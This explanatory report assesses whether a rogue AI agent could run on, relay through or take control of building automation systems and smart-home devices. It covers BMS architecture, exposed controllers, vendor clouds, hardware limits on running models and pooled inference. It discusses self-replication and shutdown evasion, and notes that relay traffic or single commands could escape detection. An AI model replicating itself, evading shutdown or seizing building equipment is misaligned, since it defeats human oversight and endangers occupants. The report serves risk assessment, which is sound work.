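# Building automation and smart devices as hosts or targets for rogue AI

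## What would it mean for a rogue AI to use a building or a home?

Small computers control the equipment in most large modern buildings. They open dampers, dim lights, release door locks and raise alarms, and they usually share a network. Homes have a less integrated set of devices, including voice-controlled speakers, thermostats, cameras and vacuum cleaners that map the floor. AI safety researchers study what would happen if an AI system began to act on computers without permission and kept itself running beyond its developer's control. The question is whether such a system could run on building and home devices, route its traffic through them, or take control of the equipment they operate.

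Here, a rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers without its developer's or operator's permission and outside their control. In an agent, a program connects an AI model to tools. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The definition doesn't require malice or any particular motive.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI system might start spreading across other people's machines: a person may release it on purpose, or it may start on its own initiative. Either agent would need the same things from a thermostat, but the difference matters a good deal for how likely the scenario is, because an agent acting on its own must have some tendency to spread as well as the ability. If it is a leading company's model,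 it must also get its own files out of the company or build a substitute.

### An office building, from the bottom up

In an office, a temperature sensor sits on the ceiling, and a motor in the duct above it turns a damper to let in more or less cool air. Both are wired to a field controller, a small computer that runs one piece of equipment, such as the air handler that supplies air to one floor of the building. The controller repeatedly compares the temperature with a target and adjusts the damper. It can usually keep doing this when the rest of the network is down.

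A larger machine, the supervisory controller, sits above the field controllers. It coordinates many of them, stores the timetable for nights and weekends, and links them to the building's network. Above it is a server, often an ordinary PC, where the facilities staff see floor plans, past readings and alarms. Together these make up the building management system, or BMS. According to *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study of such equipment near American data centres by the security company TrendAI, a BMS typically covers heating, ventilation, air conditioning, lighting, access control and the monitoring of fire alarms. Engineers class a BMS as operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or operate physical equipment.

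The layers communicate mostly over BACnet, a standard that engineers began developing in the late 1980s and published in 1995. They designed it to let one maker's chiller work with another maker's controller, not for security, and its original form does not check who sends a command. TrendAI notes that a BACnet device often answers a query with its maker, software version, a name such as "Chiller Plant B" and a list of every sensor and motor it handles. Many buildings also have an integrating platform that puts equipment from several makers on one screen. A common one is the Niagara Framework, from Honeywell's subsidiary Tridium, and access to it can mean access to the whole building's automation.

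The last layer is remote access. An outside contractor often maintains the BMS and prefers to log in remotely rather than travel to the building. Careful owners provide a protected connection for this, but others leave the controller reachable by anyone on the internet, which makes it an exposed device. TrendAI judged that the exposure in its examples was deliberate, for the convenience of remote access.

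### A home and the companies behind it

A home has no server room or facilities staff, and its nearest equivalent to a supervisory controller is the hub, often a smart speaker or display, which connects to bulbs, locks and thermostats over Wi-Fi or a low-power radio. A robot vacuum has wheels, a suction motor, a laser or camera for mapping, and enough processing power to navigate.

Much of the control over these devices runs through the manufacturer's servers, known as the vendor cloud. When someone on a train taps "start cleaning", the phone typically sends the command to the vendor cloud, which passes it to the vacuum over a connection the vacuum keeps open. Software updates arrive the same way. Some hubs can work without the cloud, but many products lose functions when they do. The vendor cloud is therefore a weak point for homes. An intruder in an office's BMS can control one building,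 or one owner's buildings, but an intruder in a vendor cloud could command devices in a great many homes at once. Someone with a stolen account password can also control a home's devices without access to the home network.

### What a model needs in order to run

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. Training sets the values of the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in text and produces its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so an agent built on one does not need to steal the weights from a developer.

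Running a model first requires enough memory to hold it. A model with N weights, stored at b bits each, takes up N × b / 8 bytes, plus some working space for the text it is processing. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights. Its file was about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte (8 bits) per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take about 244 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 61. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, is the main way to fit a model into a smaller machine. It reduces accuracy somewhat, usually more as the number of bits falls.

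Speed is a separate constraint. It is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second, because the processor must read all the weights used in the calculation to produce each token. A model with 27 billion weights occupies 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. If it uses all of them for every token, producing ten tokens a second requires reading about 135 gigabytes a second. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token (the "A10B" in the Qwen model's name means that it uses about 10 billion), which reduces the amount of data read but not the storage needed.

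Accelerators are chips built for this arithmetic. The best known are graphics processors, or GPUs; phones and some household devices have smaller ones called NPUs. Air and colleagues ran the 122-billion-weight model on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a 27-billion-weight model on one such GPU. A field controller has far less computing power and memory than either setup.

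### Hosting, relaying and control

"Using" a device can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Hosting means running the model itself on the device, as an agent would if it copied a small open-weight model onto a building's BMS server and ran it there. The device needs enough memory and disk space for the weights, a processor fast enough to be useful, and software to serve the model, and it must still do its normal job. Hosting gives the agent independence. The copies that Air and colleagues observed ran their own inference and needed nothing from outside after the transfer, so a defender would have had to disable every one.

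Relaying requires much less of a device than running the model, because the device runs only a small program while the model runs elsewhere. For example, a hijacked home camera could forward messages between a distant model and other machines. The device needs a network connection, a little memory and the ability to run a program its maker did not install. Criminals have used such devices for years to build botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices under common command.

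Even on capable servers, hosting a model is harder than launching only the agent's program. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers gave an agent administrator access to five machines intended for GPU work, so it did not have to break in. In 32 trials, the agent launched an ordinary copy of its program 93.8% of the time. When it also had to set up a working model on the machine and connect the copy to it, the rate fell to 68.8%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to the extra engineering, which included dealing with missing software, configuring the model server and checking that other programs could connect. On most building and household equipment, hosting would fail earlier because the devices have too little memory.

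Control means being able to read a device's sensors or command what it operates. For example, an agent has control if it can change a server room's target temperature or watch through a robot vacuum's camera. This requires no spare computing power on the device, and sometimes the agent doesn't need to install any software there either. It needs a way to communicate with the device and a valid credential if the device requires one. The smallest field controllers are useless for hosting an AI, but they may matter most for control because they operate equipment such as motors and valves.

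The distinction also affects how the agent could be shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI system can replicate reliably, switching off servers or monitoring calls to the model stops working as a safeguard. That worry is reasonable for hosted copies, but even a thousand relays still depend on a model running somewhere. If the model's provider or the owner of the machine running it cuts it off, only ordinary malware remains on the relays.

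### The threat model behind the question

The most influential source for the idea of an AI system that keeps itself going in the wild is METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) described METR's notion of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities: making money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime; using money or other resources to get more computing power; installing its own weights and supporting software on new systems and improving itself; and recognising a failing strategy and switching to another.

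METR deliberately excluded the ability to escape from a developer from its measure. It wanted the measure to apply even if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights, which would make escape unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, the only models that could realistically fit on small devices.

In November 2024 METR followed this with the rogue replication threat model, which concerns agents that use the abilities listed in the earlier definition. Air and colleagues describe it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Neither the definition nor the threat model gives special attention to hijacked devices such as thermostats. In the 2023 definition, the agent earns money and uses it to obtain computing power, and household or building equipment could count only among the "other resources".

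Later definitions differ in how much they require. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica, with weights, application code and the software needed to run it. By that standard, relaying is not replication, however far it spreads. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that all three list self-replication as a core capability, alongside acquiring resources and self-improvement.

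### How the AI companies have treated it

The companies' own safety frameworks have moved the other way. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The October 2024 version replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which would prompt further testing and speed up the preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, but no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it first considered, required its next tier of safeguards.

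Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The real concern was more capable systems that earn revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, but none for self-replication: two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for automated research, and one is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest, but Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mostly to AI systems working inside AI companies, where the danger is sabotage.

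OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made a similar move for a different reason. The company had tracked "model autonomy" as one category. It split this up, keeping self-improvement among the capabilities that can hold back a release and making autonomous replication a "research category" because it considered the threat models not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

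OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also excludes anything an agent does with abilities tracked elsewhere, and cybersecurity is tracked. An agent that broke into building controllers would therefore largely fall under the cybersecurity rules, which do restrict releases, so the gap is narrower than the demotion suggests. Some gap remains because an agent could gain control through a default password without much hacking skill. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the principle itself, arguing that a policy of defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed, above all for autonomous replication. His objection has some force for devices that few people think of as computers.

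Evaluators outside the companies have kept measuring self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts a simplified form of it as one of its three areas of risk from autonomy.

### What plausibility depends on

Whether a rogue AI would use a building or home depends on whether the devices have enough computing power, whether the AI can gain access, whether it has a reason to prefer these devices, and whether it is unlikely to be noticed. Computing power mainly limits hosting. Every use requires access, but this may come through a contractor's login or a vendor's cloud service rather than the device's own software.

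The question of why a rogue AI would prefer these devices gets too little attention. According to Air and colleagues' figures, a GPU able to run a model with 27 billion weights rents for one to two dollars an hour. At that price, an agent with any income would have little reason to hijack robot vacuums for computing power. Hijacking might be worth the trouble if the agent couldn't pay or if hosting companies kept closing its accounts. The price comparison doesn't apply if the agent wants to control a particular building, because renting a server wouldn't give it access to that building's doors and chillers.

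Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-serving processes, and network scanning. They add that such activity is routine where people develop AI, which makes detection harder there. It would stand out on a building network, where controllers exchange short messages with the same few machines every day, and a transfer of 119 gigabytes would be obvious to anyone who looked. But a relay moves far less data, and a single command to raise a temperature can look exactly like one from the facilities desk.

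## How much computing power does one device have?

Relaying and control need so little computing power that almost any networked device can support them, so a device's specifications matter mainly for hosting.

Many building controllers have less computing power than a cheap phone. The CX8091, a small BACnet controller that Beckhoff still delivers but no longer recommends for new projects, has one 400 MHz processor core and 64 megabytes of memory. Tridium's *JACE 9000 controller* data sheet lists four cores, 2 gigabytes of memory and 8 gigabytes of storage for a current supervisory controller. The *JACE 8000 controller* data sheet lists one core and 1 gigabyte of memory for its predecessor. The Home Assistant Green, a small box that runs open-source home-automation software, has four cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nabu Casa's *Home Assistant Green Datasheet* (2024). Its chip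 also includes a small neural processing unit (NPU) rated at 0.8 TOPS (trillions of simple operations a second), according to the hardware news site CNX Software.

Many legged and humanoid robots carry one of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are compact computers with a built-in GPU. Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) tested one of the cheaper modules, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, in *Cloud to Edge*. NVIDIA sells the top module, the Jetson AGX Thor, mainly for humanoids.

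| Device | Processor | Memory | Peak memory bandwidth | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field controller (Beckhoff CX8091) | 1 Arm9 core, 400 MHz | 64 MB | under 1 GB/s | none |
| Older supervisory controller (JACE 8000) | 1 Cortex-A8 core, 1 GHz | 1 GB | about 1.6 GB/s | none |
| Supervisory controller (JACE 9000) | 4-core NXP i.MX 8M Plus | 2 GB | about 16 GB/s | small NPU in some versions of the chip |
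| Smart speaker, TV box or robot vacuum (typical) | usually 4 small Arm cores | roughly 0.5–4 GB | rarely published | sometimes a small NPU |
| Home hub (Home Assistant Green) | 4 Cortex-A55 cores, 1.8 GHz | 4 GB | about 8 GB/s | 0.8 TOPS NPU |
| BMS server (typical office PC) | desktop processor | 16–32 GB | about 50 GB/s | often only basic graphics |
| Robot with Jetson Orin Nano Super | 6 Cortex-A78AE cores, 1.7 GHz | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | GPU, 67 TOPS |
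| Humanoid with Jetson AGX Thor | 14 Arm cores | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | large GPU |

The bandwidths marked "about" are theoretical peaks, calculated from the type of memory and the width of the chip's connection to it. The rows marked "typical" describe ordinary products because makers of speakers and vacuums seldom publish full specifications.

### Two rules for memory and speed

The first rule is the memory formula from earlier: number of weights × bits per weight / 8 gives the bytes needed. The second puts a ceiling on speed:

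tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 1 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 0.5 gigabytes, so in theory it fits in a JACE 9000 or a home hub. If the device can read 10 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the Home Assistant Green can, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second, or about 15 English words, which would be fast enough for a conversation.

A 27-billion-weight model needs 13.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. Of the devices in the table, only the office PC and the Thor module could hold it, unless an agent could split the model across several devices. The maximum speed would be just under 4 tokens a second on the PC and about 20 on the Thor.

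Field controllers fail the first rule. The smallest model that Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) tested in *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* has 135 million weights and can do little more than simple text tasks. At 4 bits per weight, it would need 67.5 megabytes of memory, but the CX8091 has 64 megabytes in total. Newer field controllers generally have more memory, but their makers still size it for reading sensors and moving dampers.

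The number of weights in a model can be a poor guide to its speed, since some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap computers about the size of a credit card. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, with a 4.2-gigabyte file, generated 6.4 tokens a second, while Mistral 7B, which has a 4.4-gigabyte file and uses all its weights for every token, generated 1.9.

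*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model that passes text through the same layers twice. This makes the model more capable without enlarging its file, but the processor has to read most of the weights twice per token, which roughly halves the maximum speed.

### Why real devices fall short of the rules

Besides its weights, a running model stores intermediate results in memory for every token in its context (the text it is working with), so it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, these results take up about 32 kilobytes per token, because each of its 16 layers stores two lists of 512 numbers at 2 bytes per number.

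A short question therefore needs almost no working memory, but agents build up long contexts from instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier commands. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) examines a deployed home-automation system called Wactorz. Each time Wactorz asked a model to command a device, it also sent the full list of the site's devices, and the input averaged 28,122 tokens. At 32 kilobytes each, those tokens would need about 0.9 gigabytes, more than Llama's weights at 4 bits. Together, the weights and context would leave a JACE 9000 with less than half a gigabyte for its operating system and normal work.

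Much larger machines can hit the same limit. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes an attempt to run the double-pass model at 16 bits per weight on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The second pass doubles the peak memory for intermediate results, which ruled out the long reasoning that agent tasks require. To test the model properly, the researchers had to change how it processed its input and fix several bugs.

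Heat is another constraint. Small computers slow themselves down when they get too hot, so a speed measured over a minute or two may not last through hours of agent work. Lamouille and colleagues warn that temperature changes may have affected their own speed figures. Nguyen and Nguyen measured peak power draws of 8 watts on a Raspberry Pi 4, 10 on a Pi 5 and 14 on the faster Orange Pi 5 Pro while the boards ran models. The Home Assistant Green, which has a small plastic case, draws about 3 watts under load, according to Smartify's retail listing *Smart Home Hub*. It draws less mostly because its chip is slower.

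A rogue AI would also have to share the processor with the device's normal work. Nguyen and Nguyen switched off background services before testing, but if an intruder did that on a building controller, the air handlers would stop responding and someone would notice. A robot vacuum needs its processor to navigate. Hosting would be easier while the vacuum was docked, but even then the AI would have to share the processor with the manufacturer's background software.

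### Measured speeds on small boards

Lamouille and colleagues ran each model on boards with 8 gigabytes of memory. These are some of their results for models that read all their weights for every token, each stored in a common 4-bit format:

| Model | Weights | File size | Raspberry Pi 4, tokens/s | Raspberry Pi 5, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.5 GB | 5.7 | 14.2 |
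| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.8 GB | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.4 GB | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 2.0 GB | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 2.5 GB | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 4.4 GB | 0.64 | 1.9 |

The files are larger than the first rule predicts because "4-bit" formats store some of the weights at higher precision. The measurements fit the second rule well. A Pi 5 can read at most about 17 gigabytes a second, which caps Mistral 7B at 3.9 tokens a second. In tests on the Pi 5, Mistral 7B and the other models in the table ran at roughly half their caps.

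The Pi 4 is probably the better guide to household and building equipment. The Home Assistant Green and the JACE 9000 use smaller, more energy-efficient processor cores than the Pi 4, so without an accelerator they would probably run a model no faster. For a model with 3 or 4 billion weights, that means one or two tokens a second, if the device has enough memory.

Nguyen and Nguyen's results are broadly consistent with these. Models with up to 1.5 billion weights generated 5 to 15 tokens a second on their Pi 5, and models with 3 billion generated 2 to 5. They also found that software can matter as much as hardware. On the Orange Pi, one program for running models was up to four times as fast as another, and it slowed down when they gave it more than four processor cores.

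Renney and colleagues report much lower speeds for the Pi 5's processor, under 0.4 tokens a second for models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. That is more than ten times slower than either of the other studies found, so their configuration was probably at fault. Their figures for accelerators are more useful. The Jetson Orin Nano Super generated about 9 to 11 tokens a second with models of that size and 6.3 with a 3-billion-weight model, while drawing 12 to 13 watts. Its bandwidth would allow far more, and part of the gap arises because they included the wait before the first token when calculating speed.

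### What a model that fits can do as an agent

A slow model is less of a problem for a rogue agent than for a person waiting for an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that the 2.6-billion-weight MiniCPM5-2B wrote about 19,000 tokens per task in its main set of tests. At 2 tokens a second, the speed Lamouille and colleagues measured on a Pi 4 for a model of nearly that size, each task would take more than two and a half hours. An agent with no deadline could tolerate that, so whether the model can do the task at all matters much more than its speed.

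Terminal-Bench is a reasonable test of the skills a hosted agent would need to maintain itself or set up a copy. It gives an agent a computer's command line and jobs such as installing software, repairing a broken configuration or writing a program. The *TMax 2B* page reports results for a family of models that the American research institute Ai2 trained specifically for command-line work. On version 2.1 of the test, the 2-billion-weight model succeeded 4.2% of the time, the 4-billion one 19.9%, the 9-billion one 28.8% and the 27-billion one 44.9%. At 4 bits per weight, their weights take up 1, 2, 4.5 and 13.5 gigabytes respectively, so ability falls steeply across the range of sizes that household devices can hold.

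Newer models do better for their size, but the improvement varies by task. MiniCPM5-2B, released in 2026, scores level with the much larger Qwen3.5 9B on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it completed 9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen completed 29%. It succeeded 21% of the time on a test in which the agent handles a bank's customer-service requests, which tied for the best result among the small models compared.

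The strongest agent near this size is the double-pass Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has about 4 billion weights. Its developer, Nanbeige, reports 44.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The Terminal-Bench score is about the same as that of Ai2's 27-billion-weight model. Scores from different laboratories aren't exactly comparable, because each laboratory builds its own program around the model. For example, Qwen3.5 4B scored 25.8% in Nanbeige's tests and 16.6% in Ai2's. Even so, a fairly competent agent can now fit in 2 gigabytes of weights.

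That doesn't make a home hub a good place to run one. Nanbeige recommends allowing up to 65,536 new tokens in an agent task, which would take about nine hours at 2 tokens a second. The double pass would probably make it slower, and it needs extra working memory. Much of the model's ability comes from doing more computation with the same weights, and small devices are short of computing power as well as storage.

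Models with fewer than a billion weights can be good at a narrow skill but poor at acting as agents. In 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, a research laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released a model with 0.9 billion weights. Its *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* page reports that the model scores 48.5% on a 2026 mathematics competition that is too hard for most people, but only 28.0% on a test of calling software functions correctly. Qwen3.5 2B is worse at the mathematics but scores 43.6% on the function-calling test. The function-calling score is more relevant here because an agent does almost everything by calling functions.

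Kasnesis and colleagues found a similar weakness in an actual smart-home system. They gave nine models 280 requests based on a real house and a real office, and compared how well the models did different parts of the job. Qwen3.5 4B correctly sorted 91.7% of messages by type, for example telling an order to switch something on from a request for a new automation, but it got only 38% right when writing code for new automations. Qwen3.5 0.8B gave the same empty answer to all 116 requests to operate devices. Another small model, Gemma 4 E2B, wrongly issued a command 87.2% of the time when asked to operate a device the site didn't have.

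*Beyond Scaling* (2026) is more optimistic about small models. It argues that they are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as calling online services, scheduling and summarising structured information. But it concedes a large gap in open-ended scientific reasoning, writing code from vague instructions and tasks that need broad knowledge. Breaking into an unfamiliar network or repairing a failed installation seems much closer to these harder tasks. A model on a home hub could probably run a fixed routine and report back, but it would often get stuck when something unexpected happened.

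A small model could also assist a larger one. *Terminus-4B* describes a model with 4 billion weights that carries out command-line work for a more capable main agent, which cuts the main agent's token use by up to about 30% without hurting its results. If the main agent ran in a data centre, though, shutting it down would leave only the small model.

### BMS servers and advanced robots

The office PC that runs the BMS is the most plausible host in an ordinary building. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it could hold a model that has 36 billion weights but uses only 4 billion for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 18 gigabytes. The processor would read about 2 gigabytes per token, so a memory bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second would allow up to 25 tokens a second, and half that speed would still be usable.

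IFM's K2 Horizon 36B fits this description. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists its score as 281 on the company's Progress Index, a combined measure of general capability. Qwen3.8 27B, which uses all its weights for every token, scores 303 at its highest effort setting. On a different index from the same company, Qwen3.8 27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, and came one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A BMS server could therefore hold a much more capable agent than a home hub. However, many BMS servers are old, and one with 8 gigabytes of memory would be no better a host than a Raspberry Pi 5.

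The Jetson AGX Thor has enough memory for these models and several times the PC's bandwidth. Kasnesis and colleagues ran their open-weight models on an NVIDIA desktop computer with the same 128 gigabytes of memory. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, answered 90.7% of the 280 requests correctly, slightly more than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. On the live system, a fully local setup completed 36 of 46 requests, compared with 40 when Claude Sonnet 5 handled everything.

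A humanoid with a Thor module is therefore an exception to almost everything above about consumer devices. But its GPU already interprets camera images and plans movement, and a heavy extra load would drain the battery. These robots are also rare compared with speakers and vacuums. Many cheaper legged robots have an Orin module instead. An Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory can run a model of 3 or 4 billion weights at a comfortable speed, but a 27-billion-weight model won't fit.

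### How the limit is moving

Better small models are increasing what a device can do faster than better hardware is. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, the top model is K2 Horizon 3.7B, which scores 242 on the Progress Index. Gemma 4 31B, which has about eight times as many weights, scores 254. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model needs under 2 gigabytes for its weights and the larger one more than 15. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* page reports that the 7B model scores 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 30.6% for Gemma 4 12B. The 7B model's weights would take 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, leaving almost no memory free on a Home Assistant Green but plenty on a device with 8 gigabytes.

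Developers are also designing models for smaller hardware. IFM intends its 0.9-billion-weight model for watches and glasses, according to the technology site tbreak. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* announcement describes an agent model that runs in under 2.5 gigabytes of memory and writes 30 tokens a second on a phone. A smart display with a phone-class chip and enough memory could presumably do much the same. Liquid AI recommends larger models for complex agent tasks and coding.

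Cheap accelerators ease the heat problem in particular. Renney and colleagues tested a $100 module, 54 millimetres square, that drew about 1.4 watts while running models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights at 2 to 3 tokens a second. That is slow, but a module like this could go into a home hub without a fan. Its accelerator has about 3 gigabytes of memory, enough for a somewhat larger model or a longer context.

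Installed equipment will change more slowly. Tridium's JACE 9000 supervisory controller has 2 gigabytes of memory, up from 1 in the JACE 8000, and building owners often keep controllers for a decade or more. Manufacturers have little reason to put gigabytes of memory in field controllers. People replace home products sooner, and the makers of those products now have a commercial reason to add memory and accelerators, because a speaker that runs its own language model can answer without the vendor's cloud. The added hardware would also make the speaker a better host for an intruder.

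## Could many devices together run a large model?

A model too large for one home hub might fit across several, because each would hold only a share of the weights. Researchers have built systems that pool computers this way, with their owners' consent, and have measured how fast the systems generate text. The systems work, but network delays slow them down, and nearly all the machines tested were far more powerful than a hub or building controller.

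### Two ways to split a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers in order. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers. The simpler way to split a model across machines, called pipeline parallelism, is by layer. The first machine might hold layers 1 to 20, the next layers 21 to 40, and so on. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the next. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first machine.

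The alternative, called tensor parallelism, is to give every machine a slice of every layer, so that they all work on the same layer at once. This speeds up the calculation, but the machines must combine their results before starting the next layer. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculated that a 70-billion-weight model would need 160 of these exchanges per token. At the roughly 150 milliseconds per exchange measured in its tests, they would take about 24 seconds per token. Data centres can split models this way because the GPUs inside a server have very fast links.

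Home networks are sometimes fast enough for devices to split the work within a model's layers. *Voltron* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that over a strong wireless signal, this was faster than splitting by layers for some of the layers with the heaviest calculations. When the signal weakened, splitting by layers was better, so the system chooses a method for each layer.

### Why each token waits for the network

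A model must finish each token before it can calculate the next one. If its layers are split across several machines, each token must pass through all of them before the first machine can start on the next. Each added machine provides more memory but also requires another transfer between machines, which delays every token. This delay matters much less when the model reads existing text, because it can send many tokens through the machines together.

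For writing, the network alone sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ number of stages × delay between stages

Suppose someone spreads a 27-billion-weight model over 27 of their own small computers, with half a gigabyte of weights on each. If a message takes 20 milliseconds to get from one computer to the next, and the last one sends its result back to the first, network delay adds 27 × 0.02 = 0.54 seconds per token. For 1,000 tokens, the network delay alone would be about 9 minutes.

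More bandwidth would barely help, because the messages are small. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) split a model between laptops that exchanged 16 kilobytes per token. A round trip over Wi-Fi took about 6.5 milliseconds, of which transmitting the data took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Halving the message size produced no speedup.

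Speculative decoding saves time by reducing the number of trips. A small "draft" model on the first machine guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam got about 7.5 tokens per trip from a 70-billion-weight model by guessing ten tokens at a time. At that rate, the 9 minutes in the example would fall to a little over one minute, although the draft model needs its own memory and processing time.

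### Measured speeds

The best-known early system is Petals, which volunteers ran over the internet. Each volunteer's server held some of a model's layers on its GPU, and a user's computer found a chain of servers that together held the whole model. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The system generated 0.83 tokens a second, or about 1.2 seconds per token. That was slow, but a single GPU that had to keep reloading the weights from the computer's main memory would have needed at least 5.5 seconds per token.

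In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) split Llama 2 70B among three servers on a simulated network. The model generated 2.3 tokens per second when the round-trip delay was under 5 milliseconds, and 1.6 when it was 100 milliseconds.

Later work moved to people's own devices. Li and colleagues connected a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone over Wi-Fi and ran a model with 70 billion weights at 674 milliseconds per token. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam ran a model of the same size on four recent Intel laptop-class machines, each holding about 9 gigabytes of it. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a successor to Petals meant for large batches of work with no urgent deadline.

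| System | Weights in the model | Machines | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | 176 billion | 14 volunteer servers with GPUs | 0.83 |
| Petals, 2023 | 70 billion | 3 servers with GPUs | 2.3 |
| prima.cpp, 2025 | 70 billion | Mac, laptop, desktop and phone | 1.5, or 2.3 with a draft model |
| prima.cpp, 2025 | 32 billion | home devices | 26 with a draft model |
| Intel laptops, 2026 | 70 billion | 4 laptop-class machines | 1.7, or 5.4 with a draft model |
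| BloomBee, 2026 | 30 billion | 3 gaming GPUs on simulated 20-megabit links | 67 in total for 32 requests, or about 2 each |
| Voltron, 2026 | up to 14 billion | 3 phones and tablets | at least 2.5 |

The speeds are usable, but the hardware weakens any comparison with household devices. The four machines in the prima.cpp tests had 37 gigabytes of free memory in total, 19 of them on two gaming GPUs.

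Cho and colleagues tested devices closer to ordinary ones. Their "home" group had a high-end phone with 7.3 gigabytes of free memory and two old phones with 2.3 and 1.2 gigabytes, which stood in for a smartwatch and a smart-home device. A single device could run the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, which averaged 62% on four standard tests, while their groups of pooled devices ran the 12-billion-weight version, which averaged 73%. But in the home group, the high-end phone supplied two thirds of the memory.

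*Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression* (2026) describes a test with even simpler machines, in which seven Raspberry Pi 5 boards split a model of about 2 billion weights between them. The test shows that small boards can run a model together, but each board had 8 gigabytes of memory and could have held the whole model at 4 bits per weight.

Splitting a model across several machines can make it much slower if it already fits on one. When Li and colleagues tested a rival system called exo, it divided an 8-billion-weight model among three computers in proportion to their memory and took 263 milliseconds per token, while the desktop's GPU alone took 15. Prima.cpp avoids this by leaving out any device so weak that it would get only one layer, and BloomBee skips machines with slow connections or weak GPUs. Both systems would therefore exclude most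 devices in a typical home.

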